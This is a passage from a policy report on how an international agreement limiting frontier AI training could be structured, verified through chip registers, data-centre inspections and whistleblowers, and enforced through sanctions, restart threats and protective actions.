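| United States | Most AI compute and frontier developers | Inspection in China and limits on Chinese open-weight releases | It would have to accept limits on its own lead |
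| China | The closest rival developers | Relief from chip controls and an equal vote | More chips would help it break the agreement later |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Chip manufacturing, machines, memory and materials | A say in supply rules, help with lost sales, security assurances | Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state |
| Malaysia, the Emirates and other hosts | Data centres that foreigners can rent | A reliable supply of chips | Their rental business depends partly on customers that Washington wants to exclude |
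| Most other states | Little AI compute, but many votes at the United Nations | Access to models, computing power and training | The leaders have little to gain from paying for it |

China presents the most serious difficulty. If the United States gave China a million advanced chips in return for restraint, China could leave the agreement and use them to catch up quickly. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because the owner can switch it off. An American or Malaysian data centre could run approved medical or industrial work for Chinese customers under supervision. China would get the benefits but remain dependent on foreigners, which its current policy tries to avoid. The November rule makes such an arrangement harder but still possible, since BIS can grant licences.

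The two governments have recently traded suspensions of export restrictions. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and in return China suspended limits on rare earth exports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the American rule is only suspended, so BIS can bring it back without further notice. An AI agreement could use the same method, with each side suspending restrictions for as long as the other complied. But the latest extension lasts only two months, and a commitment that short would hardly persuade a Chinese company to abandon its plans for domestic chips.

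A state that gave up frontier AI might want a promise that others would not use theirs against it, or would help if someone did, but such assurances are hard to rely on. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Taiwan has even more reason to be wary, because the state most likely to attack it would be one of the main parties to the agreement. Taiwan's membership would also be difficult to arrange, but there are ways to do it. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and it could take on AI obligations under a similar label or copy them into its own law.

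### Two states, a club or nearly everyone

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 82% of AI compute and would need only two governments to accept it. The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with just these two members. But such an agreement would not bind other countries, just as the INF Treaty did not bind China. Washington and Beijing would also need the countries that make and host the chips to help enforce the rules, though those countries would have little say over them.

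A club that reserves benefits for its members gives other states a reason to join. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues relies on a similar threat, loss of access to markets. Chips are probably the stronger inducement, because few countries can replace them. But a club can do little to restrain its leading member. The United States already owns most of the chips and its companies design most of the new ones, so a threat to withhold them would not make it stop a dangerous training run. China might see the club as no different from the existing export controls.

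The broadest option is an agency open to every state. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, copies the two roles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set and monitor safety standards, and it would spread the benefits of AI, for example by helping poorer countries with skills and computing infrastructure. Most states would join for those benefits. The IAEA has 178 members, but its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research and small power reactors. Belfield thinks an AI agency could grow similarly, over years or decades.

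Critics of the IAEA comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock up. Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the data centres instead, but concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this argument. A treaty with broad membership can still miss the states that matter most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons.

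Governments need not choose a single form of coordination. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no central authority. Some would include every state, and others only a few with the relevant capabilities or shared aims. The paper also acknowledges that the institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and that a dissatisfied government can turn to a friendlier one.

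How much harm a country does by staying out depends on the task. Other countries can still use a shared scientific assessment that one country ignores, but a country with a large data centre may undo a training limit by ignoring it. It would therefore make sense for the United States and China to agree on the limits, for countries that supply chips or host data centres to join them in a club that controls chips, and for a body open to all countries to deal with science and benefits. The two powers could keep a veto over training thresholds while the suppliers voted on the rules for chip sales. Most countries would then have no vote on the limits, and some would refuse to cooperate.

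### How a state would bind its own companies

A treaty puts duties on states, and each state has to impose them on its companies. There are few companies to regulate. Five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from those companies and other cloud providers. A government could license developers and forbid cloud companies to rent large clusters to anyone without a licence.

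A voluntary promise from AI companies would not be enough. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported as a promise to "self-police". A company could ignore the accord without breaking any law, so if the United States relied on it to keep a treaty, one company's change of mind could put the country in breach, and the government would have no legal means to stop that company.

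The November export rule, by contrast, applies whether or not a company has agreed to it, and violators can face fines and prison. Sellers need a licence before the transaction and are expected to keep records of who their customers' customers are. The rule applies on the basis of ownership as well as territory, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. An AI agreement would need both tests, because if each state regulated only what happened on its territory, a company could train its next model in a country that had not joined.

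But export law barely applies to what an American company trains at home, so Belfield outlines a domestic regime that would grow stricter in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a risk assessment, perhaps for approval. They would also have to protect their models from theft, and data centres would report how customers used their chips. Regulators could eventually block a release. A company that refused to comply would lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

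An American government would be wise to get clear authority from Congress before promising any of this abroad. BIS issued the November rule without a new law, and lawyers have already questioned its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to change this. A court might conclude that BIS needed that bill to issue the rule. China has fewer legal obstacles. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China already imposes binding rules on AI companies, though it has relaxed some of them to avoid holding back innovation. Other governments would worry more about whether Beijing was using its power over its companies than about whether it had enough.

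### Do middle powers have any leverage?

Leicht argued that middle powers could do little to move either Washington or Beijing. The distribution of compute supports his argument, since the 18% of compute outside the two countries is spread over many states, and American companies own part of it. The suppliers seem to have more leverage, because nobody can build a frontier data centre without Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch products, but that leverage has limits. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and a Dutch refusal to sell machines would hurt a Dutch company first.

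The suppliers probably can't force the two powers to negotiate. They have more influence over whether an agreement works, because it needs their customs records, factories and consent to inspections. Objections from partners can also have some effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies, that it would not enforce the three-tier plan. The protests may not have been decisive, since the administration had its own reasons to discard a Biden policy.

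Middle powers could also contribute. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and developers together, suggests that they pool their computing power and experts in a shared programme. He thinks this would give them leverage and a better claim to take part in verification. They probably couldn't afford to build a rival to the leading American models, but testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. If the United States and China distrusted each other's inspectors, a capable team from third countries could be useful to both.

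Countries that host data centres can act even sooner. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An AI agreement would need the same information, and Malaysia can collect it without permission from either power.

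## How could the parties check that others comply?

Malaysia's planned disclosure rule for data centres resembles the first step in checking an AI agreement, in which owners declare what they have and what they do with it. The other parties then have to find out whether the declarations are true and whether they leave anything out. Baker and colleagues split this task into four claims that inspectors would test:

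1. The declared work happened as described. If a company reports that it trained a model on certain data, it did.
2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules, for example because a model passed the required tests.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large clusters exist outside the declarations.

A violator will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 40% chance of finding a secret cluster. A well-informed government would build the secret cluster, so the whole system would be only 40% reliable. Some agreements, such as a cap on the number of chips a country owns, require checking only the fourth claim, since it doesn't matter what the chips do. A ceiling on training compute also requires inspectors to know how the owners used their chips.

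RAND, an American research institute, published the study as a working paper in July 2025, before formal peer review. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, adapted a framework from the IAEA, and looked for ways to defeat each method and then to fix it. They also conducted 18 semi-structured interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, chip hardware and international relations, who pointed out errors or answered narrow technical questions. The interviews are a useful check on the engineering, but they aren't a survey of how likely verification is to work. Many of the technologies in the study do not exist yet, and skilled opponents have not had a chance to attack them.

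### Counting the chips

A register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors could compare it with the production and sales records of the few companies that make such chips. They would then use visits, cameras and identification numbers that are hard to copy to follow random samples of chips from the factory through sale and installation to destruction. Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody followed them from the start. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still trace many of them, though the number to trace grows with every year of unregistered sales.

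Suppose the records show 2 million advanced chips in a country and are accurate to within 2%. There could be 40,000 unrecorded chips, and inspectors who found every registered chip in its place would not detect them. If these were H100s, they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours. Better records help, but growth in the number of chips can cancel the gain. With 4 million chips, records accurate to within 1% could still miss 40,000.

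Two percent is optimistic by today's standards. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg published estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 that differed by 50%, and Epoch AI's highest figure for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. Manufacturers know much more precisely what they have made and sold. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on whether both governments make them disclose their records, and on whether each government trusts the records the other provides.

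Inspectors would have far less trouble detecting registered chips that had since disappeared. If 40,000 of the 2 million registered chips were missing, each randomly chosen chip would have a 2% chance of being one of them, and inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 150 checks. A single missing chip might only be a clerical error, but it would give them a reason to look further. Random checks can't detect chips that were never registered, because the sample is drawn from the register.

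Ordinary computers could probably stay out of the register for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it is barely imaginable that the Chinese government could enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers in a training project, and it could not do so secretly. That would change if consumer hardware production grew a great deal. If production doubled, Plan A, a proposal discussed there, would introduce a tradable cap on consumer chips, a redesign that prevents their use for AI training, or both.

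### Inspecting the data centres

The simplest way to confirm a chip's location is to send inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They could start as soon as governments let them in. They could also check the design of data centres, including during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities.

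A chip could also report its location. Servers in known places would send it messages and time the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner might prefer this to an inspection visit because it reveals only the general area. But the method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival government could trust the result.

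### What are the declared chips doing?

A room full of H100s looks much the same whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to distinguish these uses and check the other claims. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, test all four claims without the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | What exists today | What is still missing |
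|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | Limited versions from some chip designers | Much stronger security, possibly in new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | No complete system | Suitable devices and software to interpret the data |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Basic meters and early experiments | Reliable analysis and secure computers for it |
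| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to inspectors | Established in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about their work | Established in other fields | The same evidence |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use already | Evidence that agencies can reliably find hidden AI projects |

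The first layer would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but it would also require the most trust in the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a chip designed in California. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

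Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can design and examine them together, and some versions would fit existing data centres. However, a network tap can fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it must either store only samples or process the data immediately. Power meters are cheaper but less informative, because a chip's electricity consumption is a poor guide to how many useful calculations it has done. Depending on the task, a chip may use less than 1% of its theoretical capacity or about 90%.

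Inspectors can still check whether the declared work accounts for the chips' available time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm work that took 6.8 million, 400,000 remain unexplained. Repairs or idle time might account for this gap, which is less than 6% of the total. But if the chips are H100s, 400,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for a whole training run. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect violations on the scale of 5,000 H100s running for three months, which would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A system that reliably caught violations of that size could miss one almost thirty times smaller, so a low limit on training compute requires much more precise accounting than a high one.

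Inspectors can check that a declared training run is genuine by repeating small parts of it. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. An inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them on trusted computers and compares the result with the later copy. Honest runs do not always repeat exactly, partly because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, but the differences looked small in some experiments. Researchers have proposed defences against fabricated records but have tested them very little.

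Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder check that does not require inspectors to read code. A model answering questions in text sends and receives little data, whereas training across many groups of chips requires the groups to exchange a lot. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. This would make a large training run very inefficient and would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. The check would not reveal which model the chips were running or what people were using it for.

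It is hard to say when the technical layers could be ready. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilot programmes, then having the best security teams attack them, and only then manufacturing at scale, but they give no dates for these steps. Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research. Their most hopeful estimate was for a secure processor attached to existing chips, one version of which might take less than two years to design and test. Little money was available for this work. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods.

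### Undeclared sites and the people who know about them

Satellites can spot large buildings and, with infrared cameras, the heat they give off. Electricity use, construction contracts and orders for cooling equipment may also point to an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat these signs as a supplement to other checks, because a determined state could avoid them. Scher and Thiergart would also put most of the effort into tracking chips. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator may not need a single conspicuous building.

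A secret project also needs people, any of whom could reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, guards and suppliers may know something too. A covert project could be smaller, and its managers could choose loyal staff and tell each of them little, but they would have to keep everyone involved quiet for as long as the project lasted.

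Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower programme in which companies would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a visit would not mark anyone out as an informer. There, employees could read what their company had declared about their own work and report anything false. Financial rewards can also help. The American financial regulator, the SEC, gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But someone who exposes a secret government project risks prison and may endanger their relatives, so money may not be enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering asylum to the whole family.

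Inspectors could interview a facility's staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. People who are hiding something may contradict each other, though they can rehearse their answers. Scher would sponsor research into better lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. The CIA requires its employees to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these work as a screening tool.

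Governments can use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance without permission from the state they suspect. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies, and US-Soviet arms treaties protected such monitoring from the 1970s on. But an agency that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to take its word.

The six layers are supposed to be largely independent. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one of them revealed it. But a project with a few carefully chosen staff would be harder for all three to detect, so the true figure could be much closer to 50%. The technical layers are valuable partly because they fail for different reasons than these three do.

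### Can anyone check a limit on research?

A limit on research is harder to check than a limit on training because there may be no large facility to find. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Both amounts are below the monitoring thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so that work could have escaped monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

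However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A covert team would therefore eventually want a large cluster, and under the agreement inspectors should be monitoring nearly all of those. The inspectors could review the code of each training run for new methods that might have come from forbidden research. Software could read the code first and pass only suspicious cases to a person. These reviews would not stop a state with a secret data centre big enough for both the experiments and the final training. Scher considers such data centres the most difficult challenge.

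Scher lists 28 possible measures, although five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Some would be easy to introduce. Employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden research, which would cost little but do little to stop a competent violator. Inspectors could also work full time inside AI companies, as nuclear inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher expects automated review of code and of AI systems' work to be among the best ways to monitor declared companies, but inspectors would need proof that the review had covered everything.

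For suspected secret sites, Scher proposes international search warrants, with the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Any party to the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another party's territory, and that party may not refuse. No government has ever used this right. It may have deterred violations, but governments may also have been reluctant to make an accusation they could not prove, or to be accused in return.

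Making the research a crime would help too. Scher guesses that it would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would presumably be the hardest to deter and the most careful to hide.

Automating AI research will probably make compliance harder to check. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few employees who might reveal it. Governments would face fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people, but they could only monitor the systems they know about.

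### Proof and secrecy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection that reveals enough to show a state is complying may also help the other side attack or overtake it. An agreement is possible only if a state can prove its compliance without revealing more than is safe. Otherwise, the two sides may fail to agree even when both want the same limit on arms. In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government feared that inspections would leave it more exposed to its enemies.

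How much AI inspections would expose secrets depends heavily on what inspectors need to see. The number and location of chips are not very sensitive, and there is a precedent for sharing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A model's trained parameters are far more sensitive, because a rival that copies them has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could count Pershing missiles without learning how to build one. The country in the lead also has more secrets worth stealing, so identical inspection rights would probably expose American companies to greater losses than Chinese ones.

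One remedy is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature meant to let a program examine secret data without revealing it to the person running the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. An inspector could test a company's model without seeing its parameters, and the company could not see the questions and prepare for them. But this depends on the same chip security that Baker and colleagues consider too weak. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in this and related technology from Intel and its rival AMD.

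A more physical solution is a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected country controlled the surrounding building and everything that left it. The cluster could test a model and output a simple pass or fail. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, but somebody would have to build these clusters, and a fixed test finds only what its designers thought to look for. Human inspectors can follow up a surprising result, but they could remember confidential details they see. AI inspectors could do the same and have their memories wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

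Governments could instead accept losing some secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose much broader access in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. Companies already collect most of this information, so inspections could start without any new invention. Inspectors could also enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research without human supervision.

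An obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would give each country the other's trade secrets. The AI Frontiers article replies that the secrets are leaking anyway, because employees change jobs and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. That is partly true, but a leak that takes months and may be incomplete does less damage than permanent access. A government that believed its companies could protect their lead would have little reason to accept the argument. The article also compares the plan to nuclear inspections, in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but reading a rival's code reveals far more than that. Whole-lab inspection would appeal most to two countries with similar technology, or to governments so alarmed that they cared less about who was ahead. It covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about, so the parties would still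 have to count the chips.

The verification methods that best protect secrets are still mostly unfinished. Those that could start soon either expose a great deal or depend on people's willingness to talk. In an early agreement, the parties would probably have to begin with chip counts and interviews on a few agreed subjects, and accept that some violations would go undetected.

### From a discrepancy to a finding

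Many checks will give ambiguous results. If inspectors examined 1,000 honest sites a year with a test that was wrong 1% of the time, they would get about ten false alarms, which might easily outnumber the real violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the specific point, and then demanding a more intrusive check. If doubts remained, inspectors could ask the owner to pause the cluster temporarily.

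Refusal to cooperate can count as evidence. When a government blocks nuclear inspectors, other states may presume that it is hiding a violation. An AI agreement could also make obstruction itself a breach, so that nobody would have to prove what was happening inside a building that inspectors could not enter. The parties would need to define obstruction carefully, because a state might have a legitimate reason to keep foreigners out of a military data centre.

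Even when a violation is certain, it may be unclear whether a company acted alone or its government was behind it. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and governments to report violations on their premises or territory, since they can be expected to notice them before foreign inspectors do. Failure to report a violation would then suggest that they were involved. That inference is fair when thousands of chips have run for months, but weak when a few researchers have used only eight chips.

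The choice of inspectors will affect whether anyone accepts their findings. American and Chinese inspectors would have the support of powerful intelligence services, but each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A neutral agency would be easier to admit but slower to set up, and it would depend on governments for intelligence. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. None of these arrangements settles who decides when the two powers interpret the same evidence differently, which the INF Treaty also left open.

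## What would deter or stop a violation in time?

Detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator expects to be punished or the other parties can still stop the violation. Suppose a government gains *G* from a violation if the other parties miss it and loses *L* if they detect it, and let *p* be the chance that they detect it. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) × *G* and the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the loss outweighs the gain once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 80 points and a loss of 20, the other parties need a better than 80% chance of detection. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspections, since raising the loss to 80 lowers that threshold to 50%.

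This rule works well for minor obligations. A state that declares a data centre late gains little, so a modest penalty outweighs the gain. Deterrence is harder when the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that a state could keep getting its way against every rival. If such a lead is worth 8,000 points and the penalty is still 80, the chance of detection has to exceed 99%. A state that had gained the lead might also escape the penalty, because nobody could enforce it. So *p* has to mean the chance of catching the violator early enough to do something about it.

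Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to react to quite small deviations. They found few concrete proposals for it beyond severe economic sanctions. But they think people overrate the benefit of winning the race, because rapid and careless development makes it more likely that nobody controls the resulting system, in which case no state has an advantage. In their version of the racing game, this doubt lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 points to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A government that shared their view would need much less deterring, though the other parties could not be sure that it did.

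### How long would a violation take?

Breakout time is the time a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to gain a decisive advantage or build the prohibited system. The other parties have to detect the violation, confirm it and respond within that time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 40,000 hidden H100s, the number that inspectors could miss in the earlier example of an inexact register. Suppose also that training a dangerous system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each chip achieves 40% of a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so training takes about 362 days. If detection, confirmation and response take 180 days in total, the other parties have about half a year to spare.

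Better training methods would use up that margin. If they halve the computation needed, training takes 181 days and the response arrives one day before training ends. If they halve it again, training takes about 90 days and the response comes three months too late. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the first halving takes less than eight months and both take about fifteen. Even without better methods, the response would be late if less precise arithmetic let each chip sustain the full 10¹⁵ operations a second, because training would then take 145 days.

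These numbers help to compare remedies, but they are not forecasts. Halving the number of hidden chips doubles the breakout time, so better chip records can offset better algorithms for a while. A low legal ceiling also helps. With the same 40,000 chips, a training run would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues within a day, but would need most of another year to reach 5 × 10²⁶. The other parties could act as soon as they found the run, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. With a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶, the run would not break the limit until its last day.

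The most drastic way to gain time would be to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think inspectors can keep track of the chips. If inspectors can't, keeping the chips and factories gives up a great deal of warning time.

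### Gan's agreement clock

Gan studies how the time available for a response changes during a pause, and how long two governments would still choose to continue the pause. The main example is again a follower six months behind a leader. Under the agreement, both countries stop work on stronger AI but continue safety research and chip installation. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

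A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips to use. The time it needs to catch the paused leader therefore falls from 12 months if it starts when the pause begins to 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret programme would find one in time if it started on the first day of the pause, but not if it started a year later.

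Gan combines this with a game between the two governments. Survival is worth 1 point to each, and control over the outcome is worth 4, which they share equally unless one advances secretly and gets away with it. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI also takes more points off a country's score than pausing does. Overall, each country scores 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if both race. If one gets away with a secret advance, it scores 3.2 and the country that waited scores 0.6.

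If the leader detects the cheating in time, its only sanction is to restart its own programme, which leaves the follower with the open-race payoff of 1.0. In the simple rule, *G* is therefore 0.7 (from 2.5 to 3.2) and *L* is 1.5 (from 2.5 to 1.0). A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to deter cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for in this example.

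The cost of monitoring eventually ends the agreement. Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing and will spend no more than that on inspection. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. After monitoring costs, cooperation is worth 1.64 at the start, 1.04 after 18 months and 0.70 after 24, when both countries would prefer to race. They break even when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. The table shows how Gan's result changes with the assumptions.

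| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would choose the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month after detection | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the pause would end before a violator caught up |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
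| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The results for closely matched rivals are the most worrying for the United States and China. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between such rivals possible again, at least at first. Export controls that keep China short of chips may therefore make a pause easier to police but also give Beijing less reason to accept one.

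The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. With the payoffs above it is, because the leader scores 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. But Gan's simulation of AI development produces much higher risks than those in the game. A race from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a pause that both countries keep for 36 months. A leader that believed those numbers would rather keep waiting than join the race, so detection would not deter the follower. Safety research eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, but in this version the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

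Like the model's other numbers, the 18.9 months follow from chosen inputs and are not a forecast. The game covers a single round of decisions and assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, as it was in the simpler game about restraint. The weakest assumption is that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But the follower's own research is slow once it has nobody to learn from, and the leader still reaches the final milestone first. The 18.9 months therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack.

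Where the accumulation of chips shortens the time available to detect a violation, a long agreement needs either a detection deadline that becomes stricter over time or a way to keep that time from shrinking. For example, the parties could limit how many new chips they install. Plan A, which involves a five-year pause, would need terms of this kind.

### What could the other parties do?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of a violation first notifies it and the agreement's governing bodies. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, to explain itself. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The Council can then require extra monitoring, order a violator to give up hardware, call for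 sanctions or recommend stronger action. These deadlines are short enough for the illustrative case, but the draft sets none for the Council's own decision, which is the step most likely to cause delay.

The quickest penalty would be to suspend whatever benefits the agreement provides. An owner can cut off rented computing power within hours, and governments can reinstate suspended export restrictions almost as fast. But a state that planned to cheat would probably reduce its dependence on those benefits first.

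Sanctions work more slowly. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iran several times and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea continued its programme despite sanctions. If a training run takes less than a year, sanctions that begin halfway through are unlikely to stop it. They are mainly useful as a threat beforehand, and the threat is stronger if the parties agree on the measures in advance, so that they do not spend months arguing about them.

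Refusing to sell a violator more chips has a similar weakness. In the illustrative case, the violator already has the 40,000 chips it needs. A cut-off would make its next system harder to build and hurt a country that relies on imports, but it would not affect the current training run.

Technical controls could act much faster. Scher and colleagues mention three that the parties might add to the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. Each government would have to give foreigners the power to shut down part of its economy, and would worry about hackers using the same switch. Switches in declared clusters would also not affect hidden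 ones. Under the approval system, even a smuggled chip would eventually stop working, unless someone broke its security.

Finally, the other parties can resume their own development. This is roughly how the INF Treaty ended, six years after Washington first raised its concerns. They don't need anyone's permission to resume, and doing so denies the violator a lasting lead. But it gives up the safety the agreement was meant to provide, so it is a poor response to a small violation.

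A state might also leave openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that wanted to leave because it needed advanced AI would have little reason to comply, and the other states would then face the same choice of responses as before.

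### Who could punish a great power?

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft also allows force. A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to start, may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a party may skip the milder steps in an emergency. The party must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties promise not to treat a permitted action as aggression or to retaliate against it, and the Council reviews each action afterwards. The same rules apply to states outside the agreement, including any that have left.

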